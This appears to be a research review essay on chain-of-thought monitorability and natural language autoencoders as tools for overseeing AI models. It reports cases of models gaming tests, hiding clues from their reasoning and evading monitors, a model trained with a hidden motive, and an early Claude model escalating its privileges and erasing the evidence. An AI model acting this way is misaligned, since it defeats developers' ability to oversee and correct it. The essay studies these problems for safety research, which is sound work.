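METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. In 21,272 traces with clues that required a chain of thought, it found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is relaxed, because a trace can pass even if it gives a false account of where the numbers came from. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and later adds 7. The trace passes because it shows the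 calculation. When METR instead required the model to admit using the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even on complex clues.

METR then gave OpenAI's model o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the prompt, and asked whether the solver had used a clue. o3 caught 99.3 percent of the cases where it had and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the others. It caught about 99 percent even with trivial clues, which the solvers often did not mention, probably because the answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when no derivation leads to it.

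The experiment probably overstates how well the detector works. The solutions that used clues came from problems the model had always failed without them, while the honest solutions came from problems it could sometimes solve, so the detector may have been able to use difficulty to tell them apart. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt, because without it the models ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time. METR acknowledges that the prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often.

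### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Under this definition, which does not mention the model's reasons, a monitor succeeds if it correctly judges whether an action has the property in question.

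They test this in three ways, which a summary of *Monitoring Monitorability* lists. Intervention tests change the input, much as a hint test does, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour. Process tests use problems with known methods of solution and ask which one the model used. Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The score is

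g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

where the first factor is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags and the second is the share of good cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96.

Even when a monitor scores well, most of its alarms can be false if misbehavior is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 100,000 runs. A monitor with the error rates of METR's detector would catch about 99 of them and raise about 3,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real. That may be acceptable if the developer can easily have the model try again, as Korbak and colleagues point out, but not if a person must investigate each alarm.

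The score also depends on the monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes monitorability as an intrinsic property of the model being evaluated, yet measures it with respect to a particular monitor. A stronger monitor might score higher on the same traces. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), a follow-up by Emmons and colleagues, instead uses a language model to rate the text itself for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the output). These ratings are easy to produce, but they do not directly measure whether a monitor would catch misconduct.

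A reasoning trace can be either monitorable or faithful without being both. In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to free up disk space but keep the project records. The agent deletes the records, and a monitor has to predict the deletion from the trace alone.

| | The monitor can tell | The monitor cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful trace | "I was told to keep the project records, but they are the largest files, so I will delete them." | "This folder holds only duplicates, so I will delete it." The agent acted for this reason, but the folder held the only copies. |
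| Unfaithful trace | "The project records are out of date, so I will delete them." Only their size affected the choice. | "I will clear some temporary files." The agent had already selected the records. |

The trace about outdated records gives a false reason, but it is enough for the monitor to stop the deletion. The trace about duplicates accurately describes the agent's reasoning, but it does not help this monitor because the harm depends on a fact the agent got wrong.

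### Training traces to predict outputs

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, argue that developers should train for monitorability in its own right. Ordinary training shapes the trace to produce an output that earns a high reward, but does nothing to preserve information that only a monitor needs. Since nobody can list every kind of misconduct in advance, the researchers reward traces for carrying information about the output in general. They aim to increase the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), which measures how much the trace Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already knows the prompt X.

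To estimate it, they have the model write n traces for the same prompt, each with its output, and give pair i the reward

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where π is the probability that the model gives to output oᵢ after a trace, and |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose that a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after three others. The average is 0.25, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If the output is equally likely after all four traces, the reward is zero, because reading the trace does not help to predict it.

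The training also gives the most informative quarter of traces no extra reward for being even more informative, so it focuses on the rest. A penalty keeps the outputs that follow a given trace close to what the original model would have produced. Without this penalty, the model could earn rewards by giving its words new, private meanings.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on a coding model that often passed the visible tests without solving the problem, and whose traces seldom revealed it. A monitor that read only the traces caught 1.4 percent of these cases before the training and 37.4 percent afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. The model also cheated less, in 26.6 percent of answers compared with 86.3 percent before. The monitor caught only 3.9 percent of cases from another model, which was trained to write traces of about the same length without the new reward,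 so length explains little of the gain.

Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5 percent but raised false alarms on 20.1 percent of honest answers. Multiplying the average detection rate by the average share of honest answers not flagged gives about 0.44 without the penalty and 0.36 with it, so the version without it would score higher on g-mean². Anwar and colleagues still preferred the version with the penalty because it had fewer false alarms and solved far more problems properly.

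The method also partly reversed the loss of legibility and coverage caused by training a model to write shorter traces. On a set of science questions, it recovered 56.3 percent of that loss, as rated by a language model, and kept 80.2 percent of the token savings.

Anwar and colleagues found that on two of their tasks the traces also became more faithful, in that they influenced the output more and agreed with it better. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting unsafe answers, but the measured influence of the traces on the answers did not increase. The objective requires only that a trace predict the output, so it cannot guarantee that the trace gives the reason for that output. For example, a trace that reads "I will tell the customer that the product has no defect" predicts a lie but doesn't explain why the model tells it.

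### Whether the goalposts moved

Someone who doubts traces could see this as a retreat. Wei and colleagues had offered chain-of-thought as a window into the model, and Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 papers using it treated it as a way to interpret models. After experiments showed that traces were unreliable for this purpose, defenders adopted a standard that the same traces could pass. METR's results show how much the choice of definition matters, since a trace that attributes a clue to a dream fails one and passes the other. Korbak and colleagues also still hope that traces will give "some insight into how our AI agents think and what goals they have", but a monitor's success rate cannot support that hope.

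The defence is that detection was always a separate job, and that Lipton, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, had tied the standard for an explanation to its use long before the first hint tests. Detection is also easier to check. Testers who plant a clue know whether the model had it, so they can count the monitor's mistakes, whereas nobody has the true explanation of an output to compare with. Models can also fail the new standard. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, as reporting that monitorability had decreased relative to earlier models. Such a result would be unlikely if the standard had been chosen only to protect traces from criticism.

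The defence is stronger than the charge of moving the goalposts, provided that people claim less for traces than they used to. A developer who wants to stop an agent from deleting files can legitimately use a trace that gives the wrong reason. The charge is fair when someone takes a monitor's success as evidence that the trace describes the model's reasons or goals correctly. That claim needs faithfulness, as it did before 2025. Some researchers still combine monitorability with faithfulness. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* includes faithfulness in its measure of monitorability, so a low score may not mean that a monitor would miss anything.

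### What each use requires

A developer debugging a model needs to find the cause of a failure, but can start from a guess. If a trace suggests that the model misread a date, the developer can correct the date and run the model again. Traces may therefore save time even if they are wrong quite often. Korbak and colleagues report that traces have helped developers notice broken test environments and models that had memorised the answers. Omissions are more serious than false leads in debugging, because a developer cannot test a cause that nobody has thought of. Saliency maps had the same weakness in the search for unknown shortcuts. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, treats investigating an incident after the fact as a separate task from monitoring. Such an investigation resembles debugging, except that the investigator may not be able to recreate the conditions.

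Justifying a decision to the person it affects demands the most from an explanation. If a model rejects someone's loan application, the applicant needs to know which factors decided it, including any the lender would prefer not to mention, and what would have changed the outcome. The explanation therefore has to be faithful, and complete at least about the decisive factors. A monitor that detected discrimination in 99 percent of cases would help a regulator, but it would not ensure that any particular applicant was given the true reason.

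Applicants also usually have only the text to go on, and it easily persuades people. The 2025 study *Critical or Compliant?* inserted errors into the reasoning of models that judged moral situations, and varied how confident the text sounded. People tended to trust the reasoning when they agreed with the conclusion, and kept relying on the model even when the reasoning was flawed. A confident tone made them notice fewer errors but did not reduce their reliance on the model. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a similar finding, that traces made people more likely to accept wrong answers. An applicant given a persuasive trace may therefore be less able to contest a decision than one given no trace.

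To detect a particular kind of misconduct, a developer needs traces that are monitorable for that misconduct, with error rates the developer can accept. The traces can be incomplete and give false reasons, but the error rates must be measured under conditions like those of actual use. Korbak and colleagues warn that most of the risk may lie in cases where someone, or the model itself, is trying to avoid detection, but the models that used clues in METR's tests mostly had no reason to hide anything.

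A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. An alarm is evidence of misconduct, but a safety case depends on the absence of alarms being evidence that no misconduct occurred. Korbak and colleagues say that monitoring alone cannot provide strong evidence of this when the model does not need to write its reasoning down. An average success rate does not establish either of the conditions that *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets for such a case. Developers would have to show that their models cannot cause a catastrophe without a chain-of-thought, and that the chains have stayed readable throughout training or that another model can translate them reliably.

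### OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute in late 2026

As late as March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In September it told reporters that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was unintentional (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder. He and 40 others had written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report their models' monitorability. In Europe, developers now report this to the EU's AI Office under a code of practice (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

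In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which OpenAI published on November 10, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two measures that they expect to accompany low monitorability. The first is how well a model solves problems without a chain-of-thought. This improved with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity, which means the model predicted text better before any further training. The second is how well a model can control what its chain contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. They call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains. Most of these causes also make models better, so developers who avoided them would give up some of that improvement.

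On December 2, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar trends in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The institute found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had anticipated. Without writing any steps, Astra solved math problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. In simulated tests where a monitor saw only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones did.

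The jump from 6 to 40 minutes weakens the argument from necessity more than it weakens METR's result. METR found that traces were informative when a model could not use the clue without them, and that may still be true. But which clues require a trace depends on the model, and a model like Astra could probably use many of those clues without one. The figures are for math, however, so they are weak evidence of how much planning for a harmful act a model could do without writing it down.

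AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Anwar and colleagues offer one possible response, though they have not shown that their gains persist after further training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all leading developers to follow OpenAI in publishing how their models' ability to work without a chain-of-thought changes as perplexity falls. Anyone basing a safety case on traces would need this information, because it indicates which tasks a model still has to work out in writing.

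## What recurs, checked against a dispute of 2026

In 2023, Chaszczewicz described a pattern in research on explanation methods. Researchers present a method in a simple setting, with no guarantees for real tasks. Someone then finds a test that undermines it. More tests and metrics follow, their results conflict, and nobody can say which version of the method suits a given task or when it works.

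She drew the pattern from three cases: saliency maps, attention weights, and methods for explaining graph neural networks, which process networks of connected points such as the atoms in a molecule. One of these methods, GNNExplainer, searches for the small part of a graph that most influenced a prediction. Unlike the developers of saliency maps, its developers began with measurable tests, planting known shapes in artificial graphs and checking whether the method found them. According to Chaszczewicz, the graph methods still ran into the same problems as saliency maps and attention weights.

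Her pattern is loose, since many fields go from a promising method to a damaging test and then to conflicting results. She also picked her cases as illustrations, not as a sample. Her more specific claim is that these disputes end without a verdict. The table compares her first two cases with two that she did not cover.

| Output | What people claimed | Definition they assumed | Most damaging test | Reply | What both sides came to accept |
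|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Bright pixels show what the network used | Influence on the score, judged largely by eye | Randomize the weights and see whether the map changes | The task, the similarity measure or noise can decide the result | A map must depend on the weights, but passing the test does not make it faithful |
| Attention weights | Words with high weights produced the answer | Critics: faithful. Defenders: one possible explanation | Find very different weights that give the same answer | The weights must come from a complete trained model | Such weights exist, but the trained weights are not arbitrary |
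| Rationales | The extract or sentence gives the model's reason | Plausible, with the model's design supposed to ensure faithfulness | Insert a word that changes the answer and look for it in the rationale | The test measures only self-consistency | A convincing reason may not be the real one |
| Chain-of-thought | The steps show how the model reached its answer | Critics: complete. Defenders: accurate as far as it goes | Plant a hint and look for it in the text | Leaving out a cause does not make the rest false | Chains often omit decisive causes, and can still affect the answer |

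None of the four disputes ended with a general verdict for or against the method, so that part of the pattern holds. The dispute over rationales fits the pattern least well because it had no opposing camps. Camburu helped build models that explain their answers, then co-wrote the papers on both the search for contradictions and the insertion test.

### Definitions, metrics and goalposts

Unstable definitions are one possible reason for the lack of verdicts. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) call interpretability a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word that packs several meanings together. They warn that papers that seem to answer one another may be about different concepts. This happened in the exchange over attention, where Jain and Wallace tested for faithfulness under a title about "explanation", and part of the reply defended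 attention as plausible. It did not happen when Sundararajan and Taly answered the first randomization tests, because they accepted that a map should depend on the weights and disputed only how to measure that dependence.

The choice of metric can also decide a result. Young's classifiers, for example, gave widely different estimates of how often the same traces acknowledged an opinion. But some findings hold across different metrics. Jain and Wallace's rank correlations and Serrano and Smith's erasure tests both showed that a recurrent encoder makes attention less informative about individual words.

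Critics also suspect defenders of changing the standard after a refutation. The clearest case is the randomization test for saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues required a map to change substantially when the model's weights were randomized, but Hedström and colleagues later counted any change, which let guided backpropagation pass. The shift from explaining models to monitoring them looks similar but is a weaker example, because newer models have done worse on the new standard.

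Each suspected cause therefore explains only part of the trouble. In all four disputes, though, researchers lacked the true explanation to compare with the proposed one. Without it, they can show that a definition, metric or pass mark has changed, but they can rarely show that the new one is wrong.

### Papers that rely on the chain anyway

Barez and colleagues tried to measure whether the criticism had changed what other researchers do. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers of at least eight pages whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought, which dated from April 30, 2024 to June 5, 2025. They had GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper and assign it one of five levels, from no claim about interpretability to reliance on the chain for safety. They instructed it to consider which of the paper's claims would become false if someone proved that chains do not reflect the model's computation.

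By this count, 21.7 percent of the papers relied on the chain as an account of the computation for their central claims. In 18.6 percent, this was part of a method, such as reading chains to diagnose a model's errors. The other 3.1 percent relied on chains for safety or deployment. A further 15.2 percent showed chains to people as explanations without using them for anything else. Relying on chains for central claims was more common in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37), and about average in law and finance (3 of 13). The share of papers that did so did not decline over time.

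The overall figure is probably too high. Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and disagreed with its placement of ten papers in the top two levels. Most of the ten used chains of thought in their methods but made no explicit claim about interpretability. If GPT-4o placed about 22 of the 100 papers in those levels, as it did in the full set, nearly half did not belong there. The true share could then be about 12 percent, unless GPT-4o also missed some papers. The researchers did extra checks on the three high-stakes fields, but the count there, 14 of 35, is small and compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 56 percent.

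The sample's dates also limit what the count can show. The main 2023 tests of chain-of-thought were at least nine months old when the sample began, so the practice continued after they were published. But the sample ends too soon after Anthropic published its hint tests on reasoning models to show how researchers reacted to them.

Criticism may also have little effect because many users want something other than faithfulness. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians saw explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making". A plausible explanation can serve that purpose even if it is unfaithful.

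### Turning activations into English

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a useful check on the pattern because they appeared in May 2026, three years after Chaszczewicz described it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, wanted to read a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token at each layer. Their method trains two modified copies of the model:

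1. The verbalizer receives one activation in the place where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation.

If h is the activation, z the text and AR(z) the reconstructor's attempt, training minimises the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖². The developers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

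FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and when the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to that starting point. NLA texts may therefore sound like reports of thinking partly because the first training examples were written that way.

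The developers made strong claims for the method but also published substantial caveats. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and says that the developers consider an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The technical paper reports that NLA texts make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. One text attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA texts for recurring themes and checking any hypothesis by another method.

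They followed this advice in their case studies. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA texts mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In another case, the texts suggested that the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

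For an earlier study, some of the same researchers had trained a model to have a hidden motive. The team gave this model to an automated auditor. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3 percent without them.

### The objection that NLAs identify without explaining

In October 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argued that the reconstruction score cannot show that an NLA text is a good explanation. Its example is a text that first says a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then says the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, which may be enough to reconstruct it. The second part says what the activation does. If the reconstructor does not use the second part, deleting it does not lower the score. If the wording of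 that part does affect the reconstruction, a false statement that leads to the same reconstructed activation gets the same score as a true one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already tested whether the score favours true claims. Deleting a true claim from an NLA text hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the trend was noisy. The critique objects that the test used only claims about the input, so it shows nothing about claims of the second kind. It also points out that deleting false claims close to the topic hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, which suggests that the reconstructor responds to closeness to the topic rather than to truth as such.

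The critique also argues that the advice to check hypotheses by other methods fails where people most need it. For example, to find out whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so, the developers compared tests with real use, made the test prompts more realistic and altered the model's internal representation of being tested. Each time, references to testing in the NLA texts rose or fell broadly as they expected. According to the critique, a state that only registered artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way. The experiments therefore show that some internal state tracks the difference, but not that the state is a belief about being tested.

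Safety audits already use claims of this sort. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised an exploit to gain higher system privileges and then removed the evidence. NLA texts described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Anyone with the transcript can confirm the removal, but reconstruction cannot verify the claimed motive.

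The critique proposes three conditions for using NLA texts as evidence. Researchers should test a sample of the claims about what activations do by altering those activations and watching the model's behaviour. They should report those claims separately from the ones that only identify the activation, and publish the rate of false claims about the input as a minimum estimate of how often the uncheckable claims are wrong. But the uncheckable claims could be wrong less often than the claims about the input, so the published rate would only be a rough guide.

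### Experiments on the same objection

The critique reports no experiments of its own, but other work from the same months does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a version of its main point. Imagine that the verbalizer swapped the words "rewarded" and "penalized" everywhere, and that the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. For any such reversible relabelling ρ,

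AR(ρ⁻¹(ρ(z))) = AR(z)

so every reconstruction score stays the same, while a person reading the text would come to the opposite conclusion. No score, however high, can therefore guarantee that readers learn the truth.

The proof shows only what could happen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing their NLA texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so a private code of this sort is unlikely in their models. Denamganaï also cites an experiment on an NLA that started out making implausible claims. It reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard NLA, although judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

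Denamganaï then tested what a monitor can learn from NLA texts, using 96 conversations with one open model and 93 with another. Each conversation came with one true account and several fluent false ones that changed a detail or two. The score for a monitor is

gain = (result − result with shuffled evidence) / (perfect result − result with shuffled evidence)

A monitor that scores 0.25 with shuffled evidence and 0.34 with the real texts gains 0.09 of a possible 0.75, or 12 percent. A language model that read the NLA texts gained that much for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 percent for Gemma-3-12B. The same monitor gained 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversations themselves. For Qwen, monitors gained 58 to 74 percent when they only had to work out which conversation a true account belonged to. The texts were therefore much more useful for identifying the conversation than for telling true accounts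 of it from false ones.

A monitor could read the conversation itself, so Denamganaï added a question that can't be answered from the conversation, which was whether a hint had caused the model's answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations directly, detected this, while the NLA texts never mentioned the hint. This is stronger evidence against NLAs than the proof, because the texts left out information that was in the activations. But both models are small, and the result may not hold for the NLAs that Anthropic uses in its audits.

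*Would this change your answer?* had reached a similar result in August, and three of its four authors had worked on the original NLA paper. The researchers gave a predictor agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. Access to NLA texts did not improve the predictions. The texts usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the changes that had an effect. The researchers also report that Claude Opus could guess the causes in the original case studies from descriptions of the behaviour alone. This makes the case studies less impressive, though a cause is easier to guess once someone has identified which behaviour to describe.

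Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that ordinary NLA training makes the texts more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. They propose changing the training to score a text by the whole range of activations that fit it, instead of by how closely it reproduces one activation. In their experiments, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

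Mossing, another of the method's developers, worked with Bazzani on the practical side of the problem in November, and their results partly favour NLAs. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it answered more accurately when given NLA texts about its own activations than when given the documents themselves. The NLA texts had brought out information that was present in the model but missing from its answers. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by adding a short training phase that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. However, the judge could only check statements about the input, so this does not show that claims about the model's reasoning became more accurate.

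Their other results support the critique and suggest that a better reconstruction is not always a better explanation. As training continued, NLA texts became less likely to mention a suitable method for math problems that the model had solved without writing any steps, even while the reconstruction score kept rising. After the first 100 of 500 training steps, the texts also stopped becoming more useful for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing, who develop the method themselves, call for a training objective closer to what auditors need.

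### Whether the rounds repeat or accumulate

Much of Chaszczewicz's pattern fits the NLA dispute, although the first damaging result came after three months, compared with five years for saliency maps. The evaluations also conflict, since NLAs helped an auditor find a hidden motive but did not help a predictor forecast ordinary behaviour.

Some problems from the earlier disputes also recur here. The word "explanation" means one thing in Anthropic's training objective, which counts an explanation as good if it reconstructs an activation, and another to the reader. The choice of metric matters as well, because the same texts are useful for identifying a conversation but poor for choosing between accounts of it. So far, though, the standard has not changed in response to criticism. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommended from the start that people read the texts for themes and check them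 by other methods.

On a more favourable reading of this history, each round narrowed the claims and improved the tests. After Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the alternatives should come from a complete trained adversary. In the dispute over chain-of-thought, researchers learned to ask separately whether a chain mentions a cause, whether it affects the answer and whether it helps a monitor. NLA research has adopted some of these tests. The original paper's paraphrasing check resembles one that Lanham and colleagues ran on chain-of-thought, and one of its evaluations is based on Anthropic's hint tests. The paper also reported how often NLA explanations made false claims, whereas the developers of saliency maps had no comparable way to report errors.

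The conflict between NLA evaluations may also have an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that training a model to hide a motive leaves unusual content in its activations, which stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually a visible part of the prompt, and what is unknown is how it led to the behaviour. If this is right, auditors can expect NLAs to help them notice something foreign in a model but not to tell them which part of a prompt mattered. NLAs would then be useful for some tasks and not others, which Chaszczewicz's pattern does not predict.

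I find the favourable reading convincing for researchers who run the tests, but much less so for people who rely on the outputs. Barez and colleagues found no decline in papers that depended on chains-of-thought, at least up to mid-2025. After a decade of disputes over the word "explanation", Anthropic still announced NLAs to the public as a way to turn a model's thoughts into text, while telling specialists in the technical paper not to trust single claims.
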